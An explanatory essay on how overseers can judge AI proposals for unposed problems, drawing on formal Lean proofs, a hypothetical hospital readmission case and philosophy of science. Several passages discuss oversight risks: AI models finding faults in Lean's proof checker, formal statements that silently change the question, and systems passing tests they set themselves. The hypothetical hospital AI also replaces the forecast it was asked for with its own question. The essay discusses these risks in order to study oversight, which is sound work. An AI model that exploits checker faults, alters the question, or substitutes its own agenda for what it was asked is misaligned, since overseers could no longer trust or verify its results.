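# How overseers can judge the value of solutions to problems nobody posed

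## What an overseer lacks when nobody asked the question

People usually give an AI system a question and then check its answer. Sometimes the system answers a question nobody asked, or says it was asked the wrong question. An unposed problem is a question that nobody asked the system and that is on no agreed list of open questions. The overseer is the person or group, such as a research funder or a hospital's management, that must decide whether to accept, test or reject what the system proposes. Overseers find these proposals hard to judge because whoever asks a question has usually done much of the judging before any answer arrives.

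### What comes with a posed problem

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is an extreme case of a question whose value was established in advance. It is the claim that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on one vertical line. Nobody who solved it would have had to explain why the answer was worth having. Many other results assume the hypothesis, as Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, noted in August 2026. There was a $1 million prize for a proof, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

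On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. There was no conventional paper in English. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

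They could move that fast because the test already existed. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had produced a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it there. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the library's statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a further check in which all 175,187 modules compiled and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

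If nobody posed the problem, overseers have no statement like the library's to compare a solution with. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. To establish that, the volunteers relied on a question that mathematicians had agreed on long before.

So the hypothesis came with a reason to want the answer, a test of success, and people who were able and willing to apply the test. Few posed problems have all three. Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the Erdős problems database, a public collection of mathematical problems, holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions, a substantial number of which no expert has yet volunteered to check. Tao also argues that even after a proof is shown to be correct, other mathematicians must still understand it, accept it and work it into the theory of their field.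 That work has only begun for the Riemann proof. The guide that Rubinstein is writing for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. But nobody doubts that the work is worth doing, whereas an overseer facing an unposed problem starts without that assurance.

### The hospital network

Suppose a hospital network is troubled by readmissions, when patients come back as inpatients soon after going home, and asks an AI system to predict which patients will return within 30 days. This request has the same supports as the Riemann hypothesis, on a small scale. The network wants the forecast so that nurses can telephone the patients at highest risk. It can test the forecast by hiding last year's outcomes from the system and comparing them with the system's predictions. Its analysts have scored forecasts like this before.

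The system replies that the better question is how often the responsible doctor changes during a patient's stay, and how the hospitals should schedule those changes. It does not send a forecast.

This reply changes the problem framing, which is the choice of what to explain or achieve, which concepts to use, and what counts as success. The analysts can no longer judge the reply by last year's outcomes alone, because it doesn't identify patients whose return they could look up. They may know a lot about forecasts but nothing about rotas. The network clearly wants fewer readmissions, but nobody there has asked for a new way of scheduling doctors, and the doctors may not want one.

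### How much of the question came from the AI

Tian and Narayanan (2026) offer a scale for cases like this in *From Formulation to Articulation*. They surveyed recent AI-assisted results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression) and distinguished three levels of AI involvement in formulating a problem. They classify each result by where the decisive formulation came from, regardless of the problem's age or difficulty.

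| Level | What people supply | What the AI system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| F-0, human-formulated | A target specific enough that only a solution is missing | The search for a solution |
| F-1, AI-refined | A domain, a broad objective or a first question | A subproblem, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research |
| F-2, AI-originated | Broad guidance about the domain | The research question, with a substantive account of its novelty and significance before anyone selects it |

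An example of F-0 from their survey is the Gaussian completely monotone conjecture, a claim about how entropy, a measure of uncertainty, behaves as random noise is added to a signal. Researchers posed it about ten years before the model GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample. The Riemann proof is also F-0, however hard the problem was. All 24 entries in the survey's table are F-0, so examples of the other two levels have to come from elsewhere. The labels that follow are an interpretation of Tian and Narayanan's definitions.

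A borderline F-1 case came three months before the Riemann proof. A member of Anthropic's staff who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. By Anthropic's account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and produced a different result, that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The best earlier bound was 41.6%. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told TechSpot that this was evidence of AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". That seems fair, but mathematicians had been raising this bound for decades, so Claude had moved from one posed problem to another, and the new one also had a standard for measuring progress. The hospital case is a clearer F-1,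 since the system there took up a problem that was not a recognised question at all.

For F-2 the closest example is a set of five runs by Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The instructions named no topic and only hinted at societal problems that open data could illuminate. In each run an AI agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions and checked them for known faults, for instance whether the answer followed from the definitions. It then scored them for qualities such as impact and novelty, obtained a critique from another model, chose one question and carried out the study. One run asked whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands that have similar water regimes. (The final paper concluded that no such benefit was established.)

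Two AI reviewers from other model families then scored the five finished papers on a five-point scale. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Nobody has calibrated these scores against human judgments, so they are weak evidence of the papers' worth. Still, Fujimura similarly concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not fixed in advance by the design of the study.

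Even at F-2, people still influence which questions the system proposes. During development Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science, added a one-sentence hint about societal problems, and made some smaller changes. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs. An overseer who hears that an AI system "came up with" a question should therefore ask to see the system's instructions. Timing also matters, because Tian and Narayanan do not count a question as AI-originated if the system supplied the motivation only afterwards.

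### Correct, important, worth pursuing

When nobody posed the problem, the overseer has to make three judgments that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the proposal's claims are true, whatever their value. Importance is how much people would gain, in knowledge or practical use, from an answer to the question. Pursuit-worthiness, a term from the philosophy of science, is whether the idea deserves further work now, even if nobody yet has reason to believe it. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, make a related distinction between producing ideas, choosing which to work on, and accepting them as knowledge. They suggest that AI may most deeply affect how people choose ideas to work on, which is the least examined of the three.

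A proposal can be correct but matter little. In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent studied how tightly published weather forecasts constrain the probability that several places will pass a temperature threshold together. The reviewing model reproduced every number, but it also found that much of the result followed from exact mathematical properties of the forecasts and could have been known without the study.

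People often propose incorrect solutions to famous, important problems. In 2018 the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Live Science's *Mathematician Claims He Solved 160-Year-Old Math Problem. Critics Say Probably Not* reported the doubts at once, and the proposed proof never won acceptance. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the hypothesis.

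A question can also look important but not be worth pursuing yet. In another of Fujimura's runs, the agent gave its second-highest score to the question of whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, but dropped it because the software was not accessible. If the software became available, the question could go back on the list with its importance unchanged.

Copernicus's astronomy is the standard example of an idea worth pursuing before there was good reason to accept it. When it appeared, it predicted the planets' positions no better than the system it challenged. Some astronomers took it up anyway because it promised simpler solutions later.

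In the hospital example, patients who see more changes of doctor may return more often, but knowing this would be of little use if the hospitals can't change their rotas. The question may be important and the system's suggested answer still wrong. And a manager who thinks the idea will probably fail might still reasonably spend a few weeks on existing records, because checking them takes little work.

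Of the three judgments, importance is the one the overseer has the least information to make. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a useful scientific question should concern something unresolved, be answerable in principle, connect to existing knowledge, have consequences for other beliefs or for applications, be specific enough to guide an investigation, and be important enough to justify the cost. An overseer can largely check the first few conditions, but judging the last is the same problem the overseer started with. The paper also describes importance as partly a social matter, so no amount of data about the world can settle it alone.

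### Tasks with and without a test

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" to describe how checkable a judgment is. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

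Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. The difficult ones are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If reviewers disagreed only at random, an overseer could recruit more of them and take an average, but averaging doesn't remove an error they share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves until later experiment and theory forced them to give up the idea. As part of a wider argument about the dangers of automating AI safety research, they also count assessing whether a research direction is worth pursuing as a hard-to-supervise task.

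The hospital network had a clear standard for scoring a forecast, but it has none for deciding whether the rota is the better thing to study. Whether that decision is also hard to supervise depends on whether managers and doctors share a blind spot about handovers, which they would struggle to detect themselves.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had drawn a similar distinction half a century earlier, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He considered a problem well structured to the extent that it has certain features, including "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", a mechanical way of applying that criterion, and a problem space, which is a representation in which the solver can describe the starting point and the goal. Designing a house is near the ill-structured end of the range. As Reed recounts in a later discussion of Simon's article,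 the architect begins with no specific test for a proposed design and no bounded set of structures to search through.

For Simon, the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is a matter of degree, and whether a problem meets his criteria depends partly on who is solving it and what they can do. The same question could therefore be well structured for an AI system and ill structured for its overseer. A system that could simulate thousands of rotas might have a definite procedure for comparing them, while the managers reading its proposal had none, and no way to tell whether the system's procedure measured what they cared about.

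Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of concepts or techniques to handle ill-structured problems. Ting and colleagues were more doubtful in January 2026, noting that experienced researchers often find AI lacking when it has to find a problem rather than solve one. Fujimura's runs later that year suggest that current systems can find a problem and carry it through to a finished study. It is still unclear how good their choices are, and the overseer has no mechanical test for judging them.

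### Whose standards decide which questions count

A more radical worry is that the overseer's standards may themselves belong to the framing that the AI system's work would replace. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the general case in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most research takes place within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. Scientists rely on the paradigm to judge which puzzles are worth their time and what a solution looks like. When another paradigm replaces it, the list of proper questions changes too.

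Eighteenth-century chemists generally classed a mixture of alcohol and water as a compound, though the two combine in any proportion. John Dalton's atomic theory then held that atoms combine only in simple whole-number ratios. From then on, a process without fixed proportions could not be a chemical reaction, so chemists no longer asked what sort of compound alcohol and water form. Reviewers from before and after the change would have disagreed about what needed explaining, and more measurements alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

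If that were all, an overseer could never fairly reject a new framing, because the rejection would only express the old one. The main reply is that some values stay the same when the framing changes. Scientists on both sides of a revolution want theories that are accurate, consistent with themselves and with other accepted results, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in new findings. Kuhn gave this list in a 1973 lecture, replying to critics who said he had made the choice between theories irrational. He added that these values influence the choice but don't determine it, since two people can share all five and weigh them differently. Astronomers could do so with Copernicus's theory, which promised to be simpler than the existing one but was no more accurate.

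The reply helps, because it lets an overseer judge a new framing by standards that its supporters also accept. But the shared values work best when two theories are meant to explain roughly the same things, and they help less when the dispute is over what to explain.

The hospital's dispute is much smaller than Kuhn's revolutions, but it presents the same difficulty. A list of high-risk patients and a schedule for doctors can't be compared on accuracy. They can be compared by how many patients return, if the network asked for the forecast in order to reduce that number. If it wanted the forecast to plan how many beds to keep free next month, a better schedule would not supply that forecast, even if everything the AI system said about changes of doctor were true.

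## Check whether the proposal is correct

The hospital's managers can check whether the system's claims about rotas are true before they argue about whether rotas are the right thing to study. To do that, they need a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and AI systems don't always provide one.

### What to ask the system for

An overseer can ask for five things before reading any argument. In the hospital's case the answers might look like this:

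| Ask for | The hospital proposal |
|---|---|
| The question, in one sentence | Do more changes of responsible doctor during a stay make a patient more likely to return within 30 days? |
| The assumption it drops | That the risk of return depends on the patient, so the hospitals can only forecast it |
| The evidence | 18% of patients with many changes of doctor returned, against 12% of patients with few |
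| What would count as progress | An estimate of how many returns a different rota would prevent |
| What would refute it | Equal return rates among comparable patients, or a rota with fewer changes that leaves returns as they were |

*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a system that writes similar records automatically. It searches papers from one field for patterns, such as several methods that fail under the same condition, and turns the patterns that pass its own checks into problem statements. It produced 15 problem statements from 1,250 machine-learning papers.

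One of these records concerns bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Some existing methods use a network that links the options, but assume conditions never change. The record marks the status of every assumption: unchanging conditions are removed, the network is kept, and the possibility of reliable learning once conditions shift is in question. Success would mean finding a precise boundary between the cases where the network helps and those where it makes learning impossible. The record also describes a counterexample that would weaken the proposal, names the two papers behind the proposal, and lists terms that still need a definition, including "boundary".

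That list of undefined terms is worth adding to the five requests. The hospital table doesn't define how many changes count as "many", and the managers should get a number before the system receives any more data.

Gharat and Komiyama had five AI models score the records out of ten. SGHA averaged 7.6 for its handling of ambiguity, against 2.8 for an earlier system, AI-Scientist-v2, running on the same small model. Some of that lead presumably comes from the form, since SGHA's records have a place for ambiguities and the other system's don't. For overall quality, SGHA scored 6.0, while AI-Scientist-v2 scored 4.6 with the small model and 5.8 with a much stronger one. The models didn't score correctness or novelty, and Gharat and Komiyama acknowledge that a full record guarantees neither. It only makes a proposal easier to inspect. A system can also fill in the form badly, for instance by naming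 a refuting result that nobody could observe, and the overseer should then send the record back.

### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematical proposals can get the strongest check, a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for overseers to demand them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. An overseer can now reasonably ask an AI system that announces a theorem to supply a Lean proof of it.

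Lean keeps the statement of a theorem apart from its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows. The kernel can have faults, and Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them that year. Breitner responded with a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it and several other checkers on the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had asked it to. If several independent checkers accept a proof, the overseer should worry more about the statement than about the proof.

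Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false: for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean compiles the statement, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. In a faithful version, there is a point *x* in the set such that, for every point *y*, *f*(*y*) is at most *f*(*x*). If the system swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes "for every *y* there is an *x*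 such that *f*(*y*) is at most *f*(*x*)". This holds for any function, since *x* can be *y*. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, but the second doesn't imply that the function reaches a maximum.

Mismatches also occur in published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily think Lean had checked the conjecture. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the release's formal and informal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

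Reading the statement can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on every definition it builds on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. This ruled out the possibility that someone had changed a definition in those files but kept its name.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, faced a harder case when it formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code had proved it. That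 is a fair inference for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The inference is much weaker for an unposed problem, because if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem should hold, a proof gives little reassurance about its definitions.

### Testing a definition

Suppose an AI system defines a "late" number as a whole number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and is also the sum of two squares. The system then produces a proof that every late number is a multiple of 7, and Lean accepts it.

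The proof is sound. The square of an even number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4, and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1, so the sum of two squares leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, never 3. There are therefore no late numbers, and the theorem that every late number is a multiple of 7 has no counterexample. Lean would also accept a proof that no late number is a multiple of 7.

The problem here takes only a minute to spot, but if a definition had thirty conditions, each reasonable on its own, an expert could easily miss that nothing satisfies them all.

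The overseer should therefore ask the system for an example, with a Lean proof that it meets the definition. That request alone would have exposed the late numbers. Asking for several different examples is better, since only a trivial case, such as zero, meets some definitions.

A good definition should also give the right answers where people already know them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* defines the zeta function and also proves that its value at 2 is π²/6, that it equals Euler's product over the prime numbers, and that its values at *s* and 1 − *s* are related as mathematicians expect. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass all three tests. For a new concept, the system should list the familiar cases the concept ought to cover and then prove that it covers them.

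The overseer can also make a small change to the definition and see whether the result still holds. If late numbers leave remainder 1 instead of 3, then 5 is late, because it is 1 + 4, but it is not a multiple of 7, so the theorem fails. Some results fail for good reasons, though. The theorem about maxima fails if the set may be empty, because an empty set has no point at which a function could reach a maximum. So the overseer should ask why the change mattered, and be suspicious if the only answer is that the result needed one particular number.

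An overseer shouldn't assume that a system's developers have already run such tests. *MathAtlas* (2026), which presents a set of test problems for AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language, reports that earlier measures of whether a translation preserved the original meaning focused on easier mathematics and didn't cover definitions.

### Claims about the world

Overseers need evidence from observation to judge whether changes of doctor cause patients to return to hospital, because a proof checker can't settle that question. The danger is that the system has fitted its explanation to data it had already seen.

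The simplest protection is to hold back some data for testing. The hospital network could give the system one year's records and test its proposal on the next year's. This works only if the system gets few attempts at the test. Suppose it tries 20 unrelated definitions of "change of doctor", none of which has any real connection with readmission. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

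It helps if, before anyone opens the second year's records, the system writes down which definition it will use, how large a difference it expects, and what result it would treat as inconclusive. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) recommends withholding outcomes until this point, to test whether an explanation predicted anything before the result was known. The system may still revise its explanation, but the record should show that it did so after the outcomes were revealed.

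Replication is worth more when it differs from the original study. Yang and colleagues point out that two AI reviewers may share a model, and that a repeated experiment may reuse the original analysis. In both cases the second result can repeat the first one's mistake. They suggest reporting what changed between studies (the data, model, institution, instrument, protocol or analysis) rather than counting confirmations. The managers would learn more from one study at another network that records the responsible doctor differently than from five reruns on their own data.

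The overseer also needs to know what else could explain the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes how Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, represented competing hypotheses in logic and chose experiments to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues present a more recent case study of GALILEO, an AI system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. One of its peptides was active in miniature tissues grown from patients' cells, but it might have been damaging cell membranes in general. Further experiments gave more support to a mechanism involving the peptide's intended target. If a rival explanation predicts the same result for every measurement the overseer can make, more data of the same kind won't help.

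### Tests for a new concept

Sometimes a system mainly offers a new way of describing the problem. For example, the hospital's forecasters had never used the variable "number of changes of responsible doctor". A variable isn't true or false, so the managers need another way to test it.

Yang and colleagues propose judging a new representation by what it makes possible that the old one did not. For the hospital, their main tests would be:

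- Held-out prediction: does the number of changes improve forecasts for patients whose records the system has not seen?
- Intervention accuracy: does it correctly predict what happens when someone alters the rota?
- Compression: can it replace several separate explanations, such as one for weekend admissions and another for transfers between wards?
- Transfer: does it still help at another hospital, or with another outcome such as medication errors?

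They would give no credit for a new label that leaves every possible action unchanged. They suggest testing AI systems with problems that hide an important variable or describe events on the wrong scale, to see whether the system corrects the description.

Yang and colleagues propose these tests as a protocol and report no results from running it. GALILEO shows that laboratory results can change what a system does next, but it did not compare an old representation with a new one on these measures. The tests seem sensible, but Yang and colleagues don't indicate how often a good concept would fail them or a poor one would pass.

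The prediction test looks especially easy to pass for the wrong reason. The number of changes of doctor might improve a forecast only because patients who stay longer see more doctors. Intervention accuracy matters most to a hospital that wants to redesign its rota, but it is also the hardest to measure.

### The hospital's numbers

The proposal's evidence was that 18% of patients with many changes of doctor returned within 30 days, compared with 12% of patients with few. Length of stay and severity of illness could explain this gap, because they are confounders, meaning that they are connected with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Patients who stay longer are there for more shifts, and they tend to be sicker and more likely to return whoever treats them.

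The analysts therefore match patients on length of stay and severity. Among matched patients the figures are 15% and 13%, so the gap shrinks from six percentage points to two. The table shows one set of invented patient counts that would produce all four percentages.

| | Many changes of doctor | Few changes of doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Short stays, mild illness | 20 of 200 return (10%) | 48 of 600 return (8%) |
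| Long stays, severe illness | 160 of 800 return (20%) | 72 of 400 return (18%) |
| All patients | 180 of 1,000 return (18%) | 120 of 1,000 return (12%) |
| Matched sample, 200 from each kind of stay | 60 of 400 return (15%) | 52 of 400 return (13%) |

The gap is only two points within each kind of stay. It is six among all patients because 80% of those with many changes had long stays and severe illness, compared with 40% of the others.

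The remaining two-point difference might be due to chance. With 400 patients in each matched group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7 points. The network would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group for the interval around a two-point difference to exclude zero. With 10,000 in each, the interval would run from about 1 to 3 points.

A larger sample would not remove confounding by factors the analysts didn't measure. For example, patients with an unclear diagnosis may pass between specialists more often and return more often. Suppose an unclear diagnosis raises the chance of return by 10 percentage points, and is 20 percentage points more common among patients with many changes, even after matching. That would produce a gap of 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, which is the entire gap that remains. Severity scores are also crude, so two patients with the same score may not be equally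 ill.

The matching could also have removed too much of the effect. If each new doctor repeats tests and delays discharge, changes of doctor lengthen stays, and the longer stays may themselves harm patients. Comparing only patients with equally long stays would hide that part of the harm. So the true effect could be larger or smaller than two points.

Even if the effect is real, a new rota might not work, because fewer changes might mean longer shifts and more tired doctors. If the system's explanation is right, returns should fall on wards that adopt the new rota, but if unclear diagnoses are the cause, the rota should make no difference. A trial that chose the first wards at random could show which explanation is right. For now, the managers should replace the evidence in the proposal record with the matched figures, which still support the proposal, but much more weakly than the evidence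 the system first offered.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

A result can pass every check and still mislead, for example because somebody found the answer long ago. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how the model found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the public database had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later search through 700 conjectures that the database listed as open. The search settled 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. An unposed problem is harder to look up because it has no entry in a database and earlier researchers may have described it in other words.

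A system can also pass a test that it designed. Yang and colleagues warn that research can become self-confirming if a single model programs the study, chooses how to score it, sets the test and interprets the outcome. The overseer should have someone else set at least one test and keep it hidden from the system.

The failure most easily mistaken for success is a correct answer to a question that changed along the way. *FaithformBench* (2026) names several ways this can happen when AI translates mathematics into formal language. In "silent correction", the AI translates an invalid claim into a true formal statement. An overseer would then see a valid proof and might never learn that the original claim was wrong.

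Such changes need not involve deception. The website's statement of Erdős problem 728, about when certain products of factorials divide one another, was vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), AI first solved one reading of it, but nobody was sure Erdős had intended that reading. Forum participants then settled on an interpretation, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) includes other problems whose statements were ambiguous. For each, its compilers chose the version they thought best captured the problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest one.

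People can also mistake a solution to one precise question for a solution to a similar one. OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the result covers only this forced case. The forced case is one of the official versions of the problem, but a reader who hears only that AI "solved Navier–Stokes" may think the result covers fluids with no outside force.

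In these cases people could notice the difference because the problem existed before the answer. When nobody posed the problem, the only original statement of it is the sentence the AI system wrote. The overseer should keep a dated copy of that sentence and compare it with the final result, phrase by phrase. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built 460 test items on this principle. They linked each phrase of an informal statement to its formal counterpart, labelled whether the meaning was preserved, and wrote out unstated conventions where they mattered.

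The hospital's question was whether changes of responsible doctor make patients more likely to return. Suppose the system's final report shows that patients with more names in the "doctor" field of their electronic record are more likely to return to the same hospital. A new name may appear there because a clerk corrected a mistake, and patients who went to a different hospital are missing from the count. The managers still wouldn't know whether to change the rota, even if every figure in the report were right.

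## State what would make the question important

The hospital's managers know from the matched figures that there may be a two-point difference in readmissions, but they haven't yet decided whether it deserves anyone's time. Before they argue about that, they should write down what would make the question important. If they choose the criteria afterwards, each manager can pick those that favour the answer they already prefer.

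### Criteria for choosing problems

In 1963 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how a government should divide money between fields of science that have little in common. His article *Criteria for Scientific Choice* used two internal criteria, whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether the people in it are competent. The external criteria are the field's technological, social and scientific merit. Weinberg measured scientific merit by how much a field contributes to the disciplines around it.

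Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight because specialists can confirm that their field is ready and its researchers competent, but seldom question whether it is worth pursuing. Molecular biology did well by these criteria and high-energy physics did badly. Scientific merit is a suitable test for an unposed problem because an overseer can ask people in neighbouring fields who have no stake in the old framing or the new one. Technological merit is harder to judge in advance. Nobody assessing high-energy physics in 1963 could have foreseen the World Wide Web, which came out of a physics laboratory in 1989.

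In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan defined a theory's problem-solving effectiveness as the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. A conceptual problem might be a contradiction within the theory or a clash with something else that scientists accept. Laudan separated the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit. Scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most so far, but they can reasonably work on whichever is currently progressing fastest, even if it has solved little so far. The pursuit test gives little help with a proposal that an AI system made last week, because the proposal has no rate of progress to measure.

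Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, had offered a test in 1970 that overseers can apply sooner to a new proposal. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have found. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, after Halley's death. Lakatos conceded that a degenerating programme can recover and set no deadline for giving up on one, so overseers can use the test to support a proposal but not to reject one for good.

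The managers could turn these criteria into questions about the rota:

| Criterion | Source | Test in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Weinberg, internal | Do the records show who was responsible for each patient and when that changed? |
| Social merit | Weinberg, external | How many returns could a workable rota prevent in a year? |
| Scientific merit | Weinberg, external | Would pharmacists or staff planners do anything differently if they knew the answer? |
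| Problem-solving effectiveness | Laudan | Which puzzling facts would it explain, and what new difficulties, such as longer shifts, would it create? |
| Progressiveness | Lakatos | Does it predict something that the patient-based forecast does not? |

For the last row, suppose the hospitals' junior doctors all change wards on the same date. Patients admitted just before that date will have more changes of doctor than patients admitted two weeks earlier, though they are probably no sicker. If changes of doctor cause readmissions, the first group should be readmitted more often, which the patient-based forecast would not predict. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because newly arrived doctors also don't know the ward.

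Some philosophers doubt that any such list is justified. In *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), Jamie Shaw raises a challenge inspired by Paul Feyerabend, who pointed out that ideas that looked absurd by the standards of their day have later succeeded. If that can always happen, no criterion can safely exclude an idea. This is a good reason not to forbid anyone from working on the rota, but it doesn't help managers who can run only one study this year and have to exclude something whatever they choose.

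### Pursuit-worthiness as an expected value

An overseer can express pursuit-worthiness as an expected value:

value of pursuing = (chance of success × gain) − cost

The idea is worth pursuing if this value exceeds that of the best alternative use of the same effort. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described research in similar economic terms in the nineteenth century. He advised testing even an unlikely hypothesis early if the test takes very few resources. Patrick Duerr and Enno Fischer have recently defended a similar account, which treats a theory's virtues, such as simplicity and scope, as signs of how much further work on the theory will yield relative to the resources it takes.

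Suppose that 10,000 patients a year in the hospital network see many changes of doctor. If the whole two-percentage-point difference is causal and a new rota would remove it, the rota would prevent 200 returns a year. The managers give this a 10% chance, so they expect it to prevent 20. The rival project is to improve the nurses' telephone calls, which they think has a 50% chance of preventing 60 returns, so they expect 30. If both projects would take the same staff six months, the managers should choose the calls.

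They should also check how easily that answer changes. The rota is the better choice if its chance of success is above 15% or the gain is above 300 returns. The best choice also depends on what other people are doing. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better when some of its members work on the less promising approach, because each extra person on the popular one adds less. If ten analysts already work on the telephone calls, an eleventh may achieve more on the rota.

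### Why the gain is the hardest term

The network's staff know roughly what six months of their time costs, and they can revise their estimate of the chance of success as they test the claims. The gain is harder to estimate, especially when the framing is new.

One difficulty is choosing a unit to measure the value of a solution. The managers counted readmissions prevented because that was what their original request was for. But fewer changes of doctor might also reduce medication errors, or give junior doctors less practice at taking over a case. To add these effects up, somebody has to decide how many medication errors are as bad as one readmission, and for an unposed problem nobody has decided that in advance.

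Much of the gain may also come from later work that nobody has yet imagined. Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, gave an example in Beijing Daily's *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), an article on OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euler later proved the same thing using infinite series, which opened the way to analytic number theory, the field in which the Riemann hypothesis arose. An overseer who judged Euler's proof only by its result would have seen no value in it, because the result was already known.

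Like Kuhn, Laudan noticed that a problem can gain or lose importance as theories change. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described the irregular motion of tiny grains in water. For decades scientists were unsure whether this was a problem for biology, chemistry or physics, or whether it mattered at all, so a review panel in 1850 would have had little reason to fund research on it. After Einstein explained the motion in 1905 as the effect of collisions with molecules, it became some of the best evidence that atoms exist.

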